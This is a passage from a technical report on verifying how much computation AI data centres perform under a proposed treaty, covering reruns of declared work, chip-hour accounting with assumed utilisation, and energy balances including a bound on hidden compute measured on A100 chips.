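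In a third trick, the operator designs a model so that a calculation that uses less compute can predict its answers. The verifier can respond by also checking the model's intermediate results.

### Non-AI work

AI chips also run weather models, physics simulations and other scientific programs. Many of these save their state at intervals, so the verifier can rerun a segment as it would for training. If a program screens millions of possible drugs, the verifier can repeat the screening for a sample of them. For other programs, Baker and colleagues suggest moving the work to other kinds of chips, or letting inspectors read the code if it isn't sensitive. The draft treaty lists limits on numerical precision as one way to separate AI from other work. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, whereas AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer.

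Cryptocurrency mining is the one case in which the result itself is evidence of how much computation it took. Miners hash variants of a message until a hash begins with a required number of zero bits. If 40 are required, a miner needs about 1.1 trillion attempts on average, and anyone can check the winning hash with a single calculation. A hundred such hashes indicate roughly 110 trillion attempts, give or take 10%. Scher and Thiergart propose using this to verify declared mining, and hope that researchers will find something similar for other workloads. However, a hash doesn't show which machine found it, so an operator could buy hashes from a miner elsewhere and claim that its AI chips had produced them.

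### Private data

To rerun inference, the verifier needs the prompts, which may contain medical records or state secrets. Some AI companies let customers opt out of having their data stored. Storing prompts is cheap, since Baker and colleagues estimate that it adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of processing them. They suggest keeping the data for only a few days, or letting large customers keep their own copies.

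The operator could also store only a small sample of the prompts, as long as it doesn't control the selection. Baker and colleagues propose that the operator send the verifier a hash of each record, and that the verifier choose which records to keep without seeing their contents. They also consider exempting small customers, but these customers might not notice if the operator served them a smaller model than it declared.

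Work that nobody can rerun remains unverified. If a tenth of the example site's chip-hours went to customers whose data the operator can't keep, that tenth could hide about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation, almost a third of a forbidden run.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to clear such hours without seeing any prompts. Inspectors would group the chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod but only slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text but not the updates that chips exchange in a large training run. Repeated operations don't affect this method, because the verifier doesn't count anything. The method may become less reliable as developers learn to train over slower connections. Where no method gives enough assurance, the draft treaty requires the operator to switch the chips off.

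### Work that nobody declared

All of these reruns start from something the operator declared, so the operator of the example site could declare 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations of genuine work, pass every check, and use another 10²⁶ on an undeclared run. To detect that run, the verifier needs a separate estimate of how many operations the chips performed, or at least of the most they could have performed.

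*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a different way to look for undeclared work. The verifier would hash and timestamp all the traffic into and out of a data centre, and the operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic.

An estimate of total compute would make the reruns more trustworthy, because faking a training record can take a lot of computation. Baker and colleagues list a limit on the operator's spare compute as one defence against fakes. Without that limit, an operator may be able to use the same undeclared capacity to train a forbidden model and to forge the records that hide it.

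## Peak capacity and chip-hours

The simplest upper limit on a site's computation is its peak capacity multiplied by time. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, the example site's 100,000 accelerators can't have done more than 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. This limit depends on which peak rating is used, and the same chip has several.

### What a peak rating assumes

In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a team at Nvidia calculates a chip's peak from three numbers:

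peak FLOP/s = processing units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock frequency

An H100 has 132 processing units. In 16-bit formats, each does 4,096 operations per cycle, and the clock reaches 1.83 billion cycles per second, so the chip's peak is 989 trillion operations per second. The number of operations per cycle depends on the number format. The table gives peaks in trillions of operations per second. Some of the entries for the H100 and the newer GB200 are derived from the ratios between formats.

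| Format | A100 | H100 | GB200 (per GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 19.5 | 67 | 78 |
| TF32 (a less precise substitute for 32-bit) | 156 | 495 | 1,250 |
| 16-bit floating point | 312 | 989 | 2,500 |
| 8-bit | 624 (integers) | 1,978 | 5,000 |
| 4-bit floating point | none | none | 10,000 |

Clock speed is a smaller source of confusion. The H100's matrix units top out at 1,830 MHz but the rest of the chip at 1,980 MHz, so using the higher figure overstates the 16-bit peak by 8%. Neither speed lasts under heavy load, because the chip slows down to limit its power and temperature. When Pedersen and colleagues had an H100 multiply large matrices continuously, its clock ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz and averaged 1,352. At that average, the chip can do at most 731 trillion operations per second, 26% below its rating. The weather also affects throughput. Baker and colleagues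 mention that Meta's varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day while it trained Llama 3. A cautious verifier would still use the full rating, since an operator with better cooling could get closer to it.

Recent Nvidia chips can skip half the multiplications if two of every four parameters are zero, which can double the rating. Nvidia's data sheets list a separate peak for this sparse case, and "dense" ratings, like those in the table, exclude it. The H100's sparse 16-bit peak is the same as its dense 8-bit peak, about 1.98 × 10¹⁵, so you can't tell from the number alone which one somebody means. An agreement would have to specify the format and whether skipped multiplications count.

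### What H100-equivalents hide

Analysts who want a single total for different chips convert them to H100-equivalents. By the ratings above, a GB200 GPU equals about 2.5 H100s in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. If each chip uses its fastest format, a GB200 GPU equals about 5 H100s, because it can use 4-bit floating point and the H100 can't. A site with 100,000 GB200 GPUs could therefore have about 250,000 or 500,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the formats compared.

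The larger figure isn't purely theoretical, since Pedersen and colleagues monitored a training run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs that mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. However, software doesn't get the full benefit of the smaller formats. Going from TF32 to 4-bit numbers should make a GB200 eight times as fast, but Pedersen and colleagues measured a speedup of 6.1 times on large matrices.

The unit also doesn't show whether the chips can work together. SpaceX, which runs Elon Musk's AI business xAI, wanted to link its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis with its other sites to train models. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that network delays and mismatched chips hindered this, and that SpaceX rented the facility to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a Croatian account of the same story,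 explains that the older chips held up the faster ones.

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 H100s and 10,000 GB200 GPUs, or about 35,000 H100-equivalents in 16-bit formats. If the training software gives every chip the same amount of work in each step, the GB200s finish early and wait, and the cluster is only as fast as 20,000 H100s. Dividing the work better or running separate jobs on the two types of chip would recover some of the loss. The 35,000 figure is an upper limit, and it can badly overstate how fast the cluster will complete one large run.

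### An account that always balances

Chip-hours have no number format. Every chip supplies 24 of them a day, so an operator can divide its total exactly:

chip-hours supplied = declared work + idle time + downtime

The operator of the example site might report 180 million chip-hours of declared work, 30 million of idle time and 6 million of downtime for repairs, which add up to 216 million. Calculating the supply of chip-hours requires only the chip register and a calendar, with no assay. If another 4,000 chips arrive at the end of day 30, they add 4,000 × 60 × 24 = 5.76 million chip-hours over the remaining 60 days. An error in the chip count causes a proportional error in the calculated supply.

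One objection is that the identity has no term for undeclared work. If idle time is defined as whatever the declared jobs leave over, the account always balances, like the plutonium account whose operator never measures its waste. The operator can record the 69 million chip-hours of a forbidden run as idle time.

The verifier might doubt such an entry because 69 million idle chip-hours, at $2 each, would mean giving up nearly $140 million in rent. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk warned SpaceX's engineers that "wasting GPUs" is a firing offence. But a government that wanted a secret model could afford the lost rent, or could order the operator to say that demand had been poor. The verifier needs evidence that the chips were idle, such as the seal on a disconnected power supply.

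Baker and colleagues propose measuring active hours directly, for example with an electricity meter on the power unit that feeds each server. Tamper-evident packaging and cameras would protect the meter. Its readings can be used to distinguish busy hours from idle ones without relying on the operator. Coarse readings are enough for this, but estimating the number of operations from power is much harder.

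The busy hours must still be divided between declared and undeclared work, and the operator's job records are unreliable for this. If a job ran at 40% utilisation, the operator could say it ran at 20%, doubling the hours it appeared to take. The surplus hours could then go to a hidden run. Even without a treaty, staff may have reasons to make chips look busy. According to *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (ypyl, 2026), a personal website's summary of reporting by The Information, some xAI teams reran completed tests to improve their usage figures. This account is third-hand, but the incentive is plausible.

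### Converting operations into hours

Baker and colleagues therefore calculate how many hours the declared work should have taken. In the first of their three methods of compute accounting, the verifier assumes that the operator ran its declared jobs efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed MFU)

The declared operations count only once the verifier has checked them, by re-execution or otherwise. Suppose the operator of the example site has verified declarations for 2.8 × 10²⁶ model operations, and the meters show that all the chips were active for the whole quarter. The calculation has three steps:

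1. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour.
2. If the verifier assumes 40% MFU, each chip-hour should yield 1.44 × 10¹⁸ model operations.
3. The declared work should then have taken 194 million chip-hours, or 90% of the 216 million, which leaves 10% unexplained.

At an assumed utilization of 50%, the same work should have taken 156 million chip-hours, or 72% of the total, so 28% is unexplained. The operator's behavior, the meters and the declarations have not changed.

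| Assumed MFU | Chip-hours accounted for | Share of the total | Hidden operations that would fit in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 194 million | 90% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 45% | 173 million | 80% | 7.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 156 million | 72% | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 60% | 130 million | 60% | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 100% | 78 million | 36% | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

The last column assumes that hidden work would run at the same MFU the verifier assumes for the declared work. If the agreement forbids undeclared runs above 10²⁶ operations, this operator passes at an assumed MFU of 48% and fails at 49%.

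Baker and colleagues want the verifier to assume a high efficiency because a low assumption can hide a violation. Suppose the verifier assumes 40% but the operator achieves 56%. The declared work then takes 139 million chip-hours, but the verifier gives credit for 194 million. The operator has 77 million chip-hours left, enough for another 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations at its true efficiency. If it uses them all, it completes a forbidden run and half of another, but the account shows a gap of only 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the limit.

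They want a high estimate of the peak for the same reason. The manufacturer might be colluding with the operator, especially if both are in the same country, so the verifier may prefer to test the chips against reference chips, or take a few apart and scan them.

The number format affects the calculation in two ways. An operator that declares 16-bit work but does it in 8-bit can finish in as little as half the time, so the verifier has to confirm the format when it reruns the work. Even if all the declared work is 16-bit, the hidden work may not be. Kimpson and colleagues point out that an A100 can do twice as many operations in the same free time with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit floating point. If the example site's chips have the same ratio, the gap at 40% could hold 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 3.1 × 10²⁵.

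Many jobs mix formats. Pedersen and colleagues calculate the peak for such a job by dividing its total operations by the total time the chip would need if it ran each part at that format's peak. If a GB200 does half its operations in 16-bit and half in 4-bit, its effective peak is 4,000 trillion operations per second. This is below the 6,250 trillion average of the two ratings because the slower 16-bit operations take up most of the time.

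MFU can therefore change even when a job's speed doesn't. During debugging, engineers switched the run on 6,144 GPUs from mixed formats to 16-bit only. Throughput stayed roughly constant, but MFU rose because the peak in the denominator fell. At 1,000 trillion operations per second, a chip has an MFU of 25% against the mixed peak and 40% against the 16-bit peak. A verifier that took 40% from a 16-bit job and applied it to a mixed job would overestimate the chips' speed by 60%. Comparing operations per chip-hour would be safer, since that is all the formula uses in the end.

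### Measured utilisation

Published MFU figures vary widely. In a two-week review of several large clusters, Pedersen and colleagues found an average training MFU of about 20%, below the 35 to 50% they describe as healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported MFU. In a separate set of 608 training jobs on H100s, the average was 25.1% (± 10.9 percentage points).

A frontier developer's MFU may be lower. xAI's was around 11% on about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to an internal memo described in The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. A researcher at a rival company called this appallingly low, but said that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives 43 to 46% for Meta and Google. These are press reports, and companies may calculate MFU differently.

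*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, reports a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 56% on 128 H100s. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports a measured MFU of 1.43% for a video-ranking model trained on six GPUs. Such models spend little of their time on large matrix multiplications, and *EvoSkillRec* describes low MFU as common for them.

If all of an operator's chip-hours are active and its declarations are complete, the formula reduces to a simple ratio:

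share of chip-hours accounted for = actual MFU / assumed MFU

| System | Actual MFU | Share accounted for at an assumed 40% | At an assumed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ranking model (*EvoSkillRec*) | 1.43% | 4% | 3% |
| xAI's GPUs (The Information) | 11% | 28% | 22% |
| Nvidia's clusters (Pedersen and colleagues) | about 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 608 jobs on H100s (Pedersen and colleagues) | 25.1% | 63% | 50% |
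| Meta and Google (Wccftech) | 43–46% | 108–115% | 86–92% |
| 128 H100s (*Deep Ignorance*) | 56% | 140% | 112% |

A share above 100% means that the verifier assumed too little, and that an operator as good as this one could hide work.

Part of the spread comes from the size of the job. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40% in training but explains why large runs fall short. Exchanging data between chips causes a loss of about 10 to 15% at 64 GPUs. If the model is divided into four stages that pass work along, chips also sit idle for about 15 to 25% of the time while the pipeline fills and empties. Among the 608 jobs, those on 1,024 GPUs averaged 35%, and those on 5,888 GPUs averaged 13.6%.

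MFU varies even more in inference, which is why Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90%. To produce one token for one customer, a chip reads each parameter from memory (two bytes, in a 16-bit model) and does two operations with it. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it does at most 3.35 trillion operations a second this way, or 0.3% of its 16-bit peak. If it serves 100 customers at once, it can use each parameter 100 times per reading, and the maximum rises to 34%. An operator that wants fast answers or has few customers will therefore have a low MFU for good reasons.

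A chip can look fully occupied when memory is the bottleneck. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that the usual measure of GPU utilisation may then stay high while MFU drops.

Some published figures are also wrong. One of the 608 jobs was listed with an MFU of 54%, among the best in the fleet, but the corrected figure was 18%. The software had calculated MFU as if parts of the model were four times as wide as they were. If an operator used the same software to declare its operations, the verifier would credit it with about three times as many chip-hours as it should. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses the 16-bit peak as the denominator, so an 8-bit job can appear twice as efficient as it is.

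### The cost of caution

If the verifier assumed an MFU of 40%, an honest operator with xAI's reported MFU could account for only 28% of its active chip-hours. At the example site, that operator would do 8.6 × 10²⁵ model operations in a quarter and declare all of them. The verifier would calculate that the site could have done another 2.3 × 10²⁶, enough for two forbidden runs.

Some of this gap may be easy to close. The Information describes training as "bursty", with quiet periods while researchers study their results. If the 11% includes chips that were idle then, meters could be used to exclude those hours from the active total, but not the hours when chips were working slowly.

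The verifier also can't rely on the MFU that the operator reports. An operator that achieves 40% could claim 11% and blame its network. Its declared work would then appear to account for all its chip-hours, when nearly three quarters of them were free for other work. Rerunning the declared code and timing it would help a little. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator may have to submit two versions of its code, one that is easy to inspect and one that runs at the claimed original speed. But an operator that wanted spare hours could submit slow code and keep a faster version.

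Their main remedy is to assume the best efficiency achievable in practice instead of a large overestimate, though they warn that significant uncertainty may remain. The verifier could estimate that efficiency from what other developers have achieved with similar jobs on similar clusters, or by modeling the job theoretically.

*Deep Ignorance* cites an engineering handbook's estimate that an H100 can reach at most 794.5 trillion operations per second when multiplying 16-bit matrices, about 80% of its rating. The paper's own rate of 558 trillion is 56% of the theoretical peak but 70% of the achievable one. If the verifier of the example site assumed that chips could reach 80% of their rating instead of 100%, the declared 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations would account for 45% of the chip-hours instead of 36%. That is still far too little to clear the operator, because chips also spend time communicating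 and waiting during a training run. A useful assumption has to be specific to the type of job, but the more closely it fits current practice, the more an operator gains from an improvement that the verifier doesn't know about.

This danger is greatest for jobs with a very low MFU. Suppose the operator declares 20 million chip-hours of training for video-ranking models, and the verifier accepts an MFU of 1.4% as normal. If the operator reaches 2.8%, it frees 10 million chip-hours. It could use those chip-hours at 40% utilisation to perform 1.4 × 10²⁵ hidden operations, about fourteen times as many as the declared jobs require. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to look for such improvements, and *EvoSkillRec* describes a system that searches for ranking models with a higher MFU.

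Baker and colleagues also propose that the verifier help the operator reach the assumed efficiency. They acknowledge that transferring technology this way could be politically awkward, but suggest that payment could help. They also think the gains are limited, because training commonly achieves about 50% already. The newer measurements suggest the gains could be larger. Raising xAI's GPUs from 11% to 40% would multiply their useful output by 3.6, equivalent to increasing the company's chips from 500,000 to 1.8 million. A state that wants an agreement because it fears its rival's AI programme is unlikely to offer that kind of help.

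Operators can fix some of the inefficiency themselves. Pedersen and colleagues estimate utilisation from two readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, the clock speed and the share of cycles in which the matrix units are active. In controlled tests, after a correction for padded matrices, the estimate was within two percentage points of the true MFU at least 95% of the time. On one job with 256 H100s, the estimate was lower than expected, and the team found that somebody had left a debugging setting on. Turning it off made the job about 2.5 times as efficient. A rival's verifier couldn't trust these readings, since the operator controls the chips, but an honest operator could use them to find such mistakes before an inspection.

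## Energy

Accounts in chip-hours depend heavily on how efficient the verifier assumes the operator is. An energy reading depends more directly on what the chips did, because every operation uses some electricity. Energy is also the only one of the four quantities that obeys a strict conservation law, so a verifier can draw up a true balance for it.

### Electricity in, heat out

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat. A finished model on a disk contains practically no energy, and the only sizeable store on site is usually the backup batteries. For one site and one period,

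energy balance = battery charge at the start + electricity in − heat out − battery charge at the end

The balance should be zero, apart from measurement error and a little heat held in the building and the cooling water. It has the same form as a plutonium balance, and the verifier can measure every large term. Electricity meters cover the supply. If water carries the heat away, its flow and temperature give the output, as they do at some research reactors:

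heat per second = kilograms of water per second × 4,190 joules × temperature rise in °C

Suppose the example site draws 100 MW, or 1 kW per accelerator including its share of the cooling and other equipment. If the water warms by 10 °C, about 2.4 tonnes must flow through the site every second. If the flow corresponds to 110 MW of heat, an unmetered supply is providing the other 10 MW. This is why Baker and colleagues want inspectors to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

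If each measurement has a standard deviation of 1%, the balance has a standard deviation of 1.4 MW. By the 3.29σ rule, inspectors would then have a 95% chance of catching a gap of 4.7 MW, which is enough power for 4,700 accelerators. Many sites would be harder to measure because they cool with air or by evaporating water.

The energy balance can therefore reveal undeclared electricity, but not undeclared computing that runs on declared electricity. When the site draws 100 MW, it gives off the same heat whether its chips are training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions or multiplying zeros. To convert joules to operations, the verifier needs to know how many joules each operation uses, and no conservation law fixes that number.

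### What an operation costs

A chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch takes a tiny amount of energy to charge or discharge part of the circuit. Kimpson and colleagues start from a standard formula for this and write a machine's power draw as

P = r × F + P₀

P is the power in watts, F the number of hardware operations per second, and r the energy per operation. P₀ is the overhead, which the machine draws whether or not it computes. It includes the current that leaks through idle transistors, and the cooling. The energy per operation depends on four things:

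r = α × (C / N) × V²

C is the electrical capacitance of the circuitry, α the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, N the number of operations the chip completes per cycle, and V the supply voltage. Clock speed doesn't appear in the formula because a faster clock raises the power and the operation rate by the same factor. It still matters indirectly, since a chip needs a higher voltage to run faster.

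To find out how much r varies, Kimpson and colleagues had an A100 multiply matrices in 60 combinations of number format, memory use and data. They measured the effect of each factor while holding the other two fixed.

| Factor | Why it changes the energy | Highest cost relative to lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Wider numbers need more circuitry, and the chip completes fewer operations per cycle | 13.5 times |
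| Data values | More bits change from one number to the next | 1.88 times |
| Memory traffic | Fetching numbers from main memory takes more energy than reusing those already on the chip | 1.04 times |
| Voltage | Energy grows with the square of the voltage | about 1.5 times (an estimate, not a measurement) |

The lowest-energy combination, 8-bit integers that were all zero, used 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The highest-energy combination, 32-bit numbers with alternating bit patterns, used 19.5. One kilowatt-hour is therefore enough for about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations of the first kind or 1.8 × 10¹⁷ of the second.

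Data values affect how much power a chip draws, even when the number of operations stays the same. Bhalachandra and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, suggest that the cause is the number of bits that flip. All four input bits flip when a multiplier receives 0101 and then 1010, but none flip when it receives 0101 twice. With random numbers, about half the bits flip each time. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), Bhalachandra and colleagues found that an A100 drew 67% more power multiplying random matrices than multiplying matrices of fixed values. Multiplying the random matrices was also about 4% slower, so each operation took roughly 74% more energy.

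*Supercharging Olmo-core* also cites a 2024 study by Gregersen and colleagues in which changing the data changed power use by nearly 40%. In their main tests the running time stayed the same, so timing the job wouldn't have shown the difference.

The small effect of memory traffic is specific to large matrix multiplications, which do a lot of arithmetic with each number they fetch. Accessing main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as accessing on-chip memory. Kimpson and colleagues expect memory to matter much more for workloads that spend most of their time fetching data, such as inference for a single customer.

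### Inferring operations from power

In Baker and colleagues' second method of compute accounting, the verifier converts power readings into an estimate of the hardware operations the site performed:

hardware operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

P(t) is the chips' power draw at time t, and e(t) is the number of operations they get from each joule at that time. The integral adds up the result over the whole period. (Baker and colleagues call e operations per watt, but the units only work if it is operations per joule.)

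If the example site's chips draw 50 MW for 90 days, they use 3.9 × 10¹⁴ joules. At 0.9 trillion operations per joule, that is 3.5 × 10²⁶ hardware operations. The verifier then compares this total with the declared work:

hardware operations accounted for = declared model operations × HFU / MFU

HFU / MFU is the number of hardware operations per model operation, which is 1 if the chips repeat no operations. Suppose the operator's verified declarations cover 2.8 × 10²⁶ model operations. If the ratio is 1, 7 × 10²⁵ hardware operations, or 20% of the total, remain unexplained, but if it is 1.2, only 1.4 × 10²⁵ do.

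The verifier should allow a ratio of 1.2 only if it can check that the operator repeats that much. Otherwise, an operator that repeats nothing has 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations to spare. This method therefore depends on the cap that Baker and colleagues propose for repeated operations.

For slow operators, this method leaves a smaller gap between estimated and declared work than the chip-hour method does. If poor software leaves chips waiting for data, they use less power than busy chips, so the estimate of total operations falls along with the declared work. The estimate falls proportionally less, because waiting chips still draw some power.

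The difficulty is choosing e. If the chips in the example got 1.35 trillion operations from each joule, they did 5.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the account leaves out 1.7 × 10²⁶, more than a forbidden run needs. The verifier can guard against this by assuming a high e, but an honest operator with less efficient chips could not then explain its electricity use.

Baker and colleagues suggest estimating e from the chips' temperature, cooling, wear and active hours, and from tests on reference chips. They think the error could be small for any one kind of workload. But the verifier may not know which kind ran. It then gets what they call a "menu of options", with one number of operations if the chips were training in a certain way and another if they were doing inference.

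When a server's readings fit more than one possible workload, an operator can understate its work. In a simplified example from Baker and colleagues, the readings from one server fit either 100 units of workload A or 200 of workload B, and the readings from another fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could run 200 units of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second, but claim 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second. It could then produce genuine results for everything it declared while hiding the other 200 units. The verifier can reject this claim because a sensible operator would have put each workload on the server that runs it best.

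Some honest operators run their chips slower than the power supply and cooling allow, because they give up throughput to answer customers quickly. We therefore can't narrow the menu by assuming that every operator runs its chips at that limit.

A few standard meters can record the power of a whole data centre, but the verifier then has to subtract what the ordinary processors, network chips and cooling use. If that equipment takes 30 MW of the example site's 100 MW, and the verifier knows the 30 MW to within 10%, its estimate for the accelerators could be wrong by 3 MW, or about 4% of the 70 MW they use. Metering each accelerator avoids the subtraction but may require altering the servers to fit a sensor between every accelerator and its power supply.

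### The most work a meter could miss

Kimpson and colleagues ask how much undeclared work could have run without making the total energy look too high, which avoids having to choose a single value for the energy per operation. Their answer is the hidden-compute bound, β, expressed as a fraction of what the machine could do in the declared format. They assume that the meter is perfect, that the operator can't tamper with it, and that the verifier has confirmed by other means, such as re-execution, that the declared work ran.

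| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | Total energy the meter records in the period |
| C_dec, C_cov | Number of declared operations, and of hidden (covert) ones |
| C_max | Most operations the machine could do in the period in the declared format |
| h | Share of capacity that the declared work uses, C_dec / C_max |
| r_dec, r_cov | Average energy per declared operation, and per hidden one |
| r_hi, r_lo | Highest and lowest values that r_dec could have |
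| r_min | Lowest value that r_cov could have |
| E₀ | Overhead energy, between E₀,lo and E₀,hi |
| ΔE₀ | Width of that range, E₀,hi − E₀,lo |
| γ | Peak rate in the hidden work's format, divided by peak rate in the declared format |

The energy limit follows in five steps:

1. The machine's energy is the sum of three parts: E = r_dec × C_dec + r_cov × C_cov + E₀.
2. The verifier can object only if E is more than an honest operator could have used. There is no alarm as long as E ≤ r_hi × C_dec + E₀,hi.
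3. Putting the first expression into the second and rearranging gives C_cov ≤ [(r_hi − r_dec) × C_dec + (E₀,hi − E₀)] / r_cov.
4. The verifier doesn't know r_dec, E₀ or r_cov. To be safe, it assumes the lowest value of each, so C_cov ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) × C_dec + ΔE₀] / r_min.
5. Dividing by C_max expresses the limit as a fraction of capacity:

energy limit = h × (r_hi − r_lo) / r_min + ΔE₀ / (r_min × C_max)

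The first term is the verifier's uncertainty about the declared work. It grows with h, because a machine with more declared work has more energy that the verifier can't determine exactly. The second term is the uncertainty about the overhead. Both terms have r_min in the denominator, because a spare joule can run more hidden operations when each one uses less energy.

Hidden work also needs time on the machine. If the declared work takes up a share h of capacity, at most 1 − h of the period is free, and a faster number format fits more operations into it:

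capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two:

β = min(energy limit, capacity limit)

On a nearly idle machine, the energy limit is smaller, because there is plenty of time for hidden work but the verifier would notice the electricity it used. When the machine is nearly full, the capacity limit is smaller. The worst case is in between, where the two limits are equal.

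### Measurements on the A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation for declared work in 16-bit floating point, depending on the data and memory use. They then recorded the chip's overhead in five idle states, from a cold start to just after heavy work, and found that it ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 W. Allowing for 5% meter error at each end makes the range 41.2 W wide.

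For hidden work, the researchers needed the extra energy of one more operation. The average energy per operation would include a share of the overhead, which the machine would draw anyway. They ran a fixed amount of 16-bit work in a 10-second window and measured how much the total energy rose as they added multiplications. For 8-bit integers that were all zero, the increase was 0.53 picojoules per operation. To be cautious, they used 0.51, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty. Nvidia rates the A100 as twice as fast with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit floating point, so γ is 2.

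| Declared share of capacity (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The worst-case β is 1.16, at a declared share of 42%. In an hour at its 16-bit peak, one A100 can do 1.12 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the declared work is 42% of that. The verifier is uncertain about the energy of the declared work by 514 kilojoules and about the overhead by another 148 kilojoules. Together, these could power 1.3 × 10¹⁸ hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each, which is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak for the hour.

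Unfortunately, 42% is close to the utilisation that well-run training achieves, so the meter is weakest under ordinary conditions.

Kimpson and colleagues also showed on an A100 that the meter can miss hidden work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity. The true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. The upper figure is probably too pessimistic, because it combines the extreme value of every quantity, and a single workload may not be able to reach them all. It also uses Nvidia's peak ratings, and would be 0.91 with the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues' programs reached.

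A better meter wouldn't reduce β, since the calculation already assumes a perfect one. Measuring for longer wouldn't either, because doubling the time doubles both the unexplained energy and the machine's capacity, so the fraction stays the same. β therefore behaves like the systematic error in a plutonium balance, which inspectors can't reduce by averaging.

### What would lower the bound

The verifier can reduce β if it knows more about the declared work, the hidden work or the overhead. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

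| Condition | Quantity that changes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared format | Starting point | 1.16 |
| The verifier reruns the declared work, measures its energy, and knows the original clock speed and memory use | r_hi − r_lo falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as a measured piece of a language model | r_min rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
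| The chip was busy for the whole period | Overhead uncertainty falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

The verifier can remove most of the uncertainty about the declared work by rerunning it with its original data and measuring the energy used. The remaining uncertainty comes from the difference between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Measurements on three more A100s were within 2 to 3% of the original, and Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules. If the verifier uses a different make of chip and the difference is 0.2 picojoules, β is about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

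No verifier can meet this condition yet, because verifiers cannot reliably determine the clock speed at which the operator ran the work. The clock speed largely determines the voltage, and the voltage may change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. If the clock speed is unknown, β stays at about 1 even after the rerun. Kimpson and colleagues suggest three remedies: a chip that attests its own clock readings, a rule that fixes the clock speed across the site, or an antenna that picks up radio emissions at the clock frequency. None is ready for use, so the figures of 0.071 and 0.059 are not yet achievable either.

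The fall to 0.071 comes from an assumption about the hidden work, not from the verifier's on-site measurements. Multiplying zeros achieves nothing, so useful hidden work should use more than 0.51 picojoules per operation. Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, converted most of its arithmetic to 8-bit integers and ran it on real text. The layer used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation in two configurations.

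Some useful work may take less energy than this, and better software might well reduce the amount needed. If the true minimum were half as high, β would be about 0.14 instead of 0.071.

The last condition is easier to accept. A chip that has been working throughout can't have the overhead of a cold one, so the lower end of the overhead range rises. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining β. If the verifier could measure the overhead directly on site, β would fall to 0.030.

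A verifier might instead assume that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers. That lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier can also rerun the declared work under the conditions above. Kimpson and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because they doubt that anyone could train a frontier model with 8-bit integers. It is weaker for newer chips, since the training run on GB200s that Pedersen and colleagues monitored used 4-bit and 8-bit floating-point numbers for part of its work.

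### From one chip to a facility

All these values come from one chip model in one computing cluster. The formula applies to other chips, but somebody would have to measure energy use again for each chip model. Kimpson and colleagues also couldn't control the clock on the platform, so they estimated their factor of 1.5 for voltage from the physics of chips.

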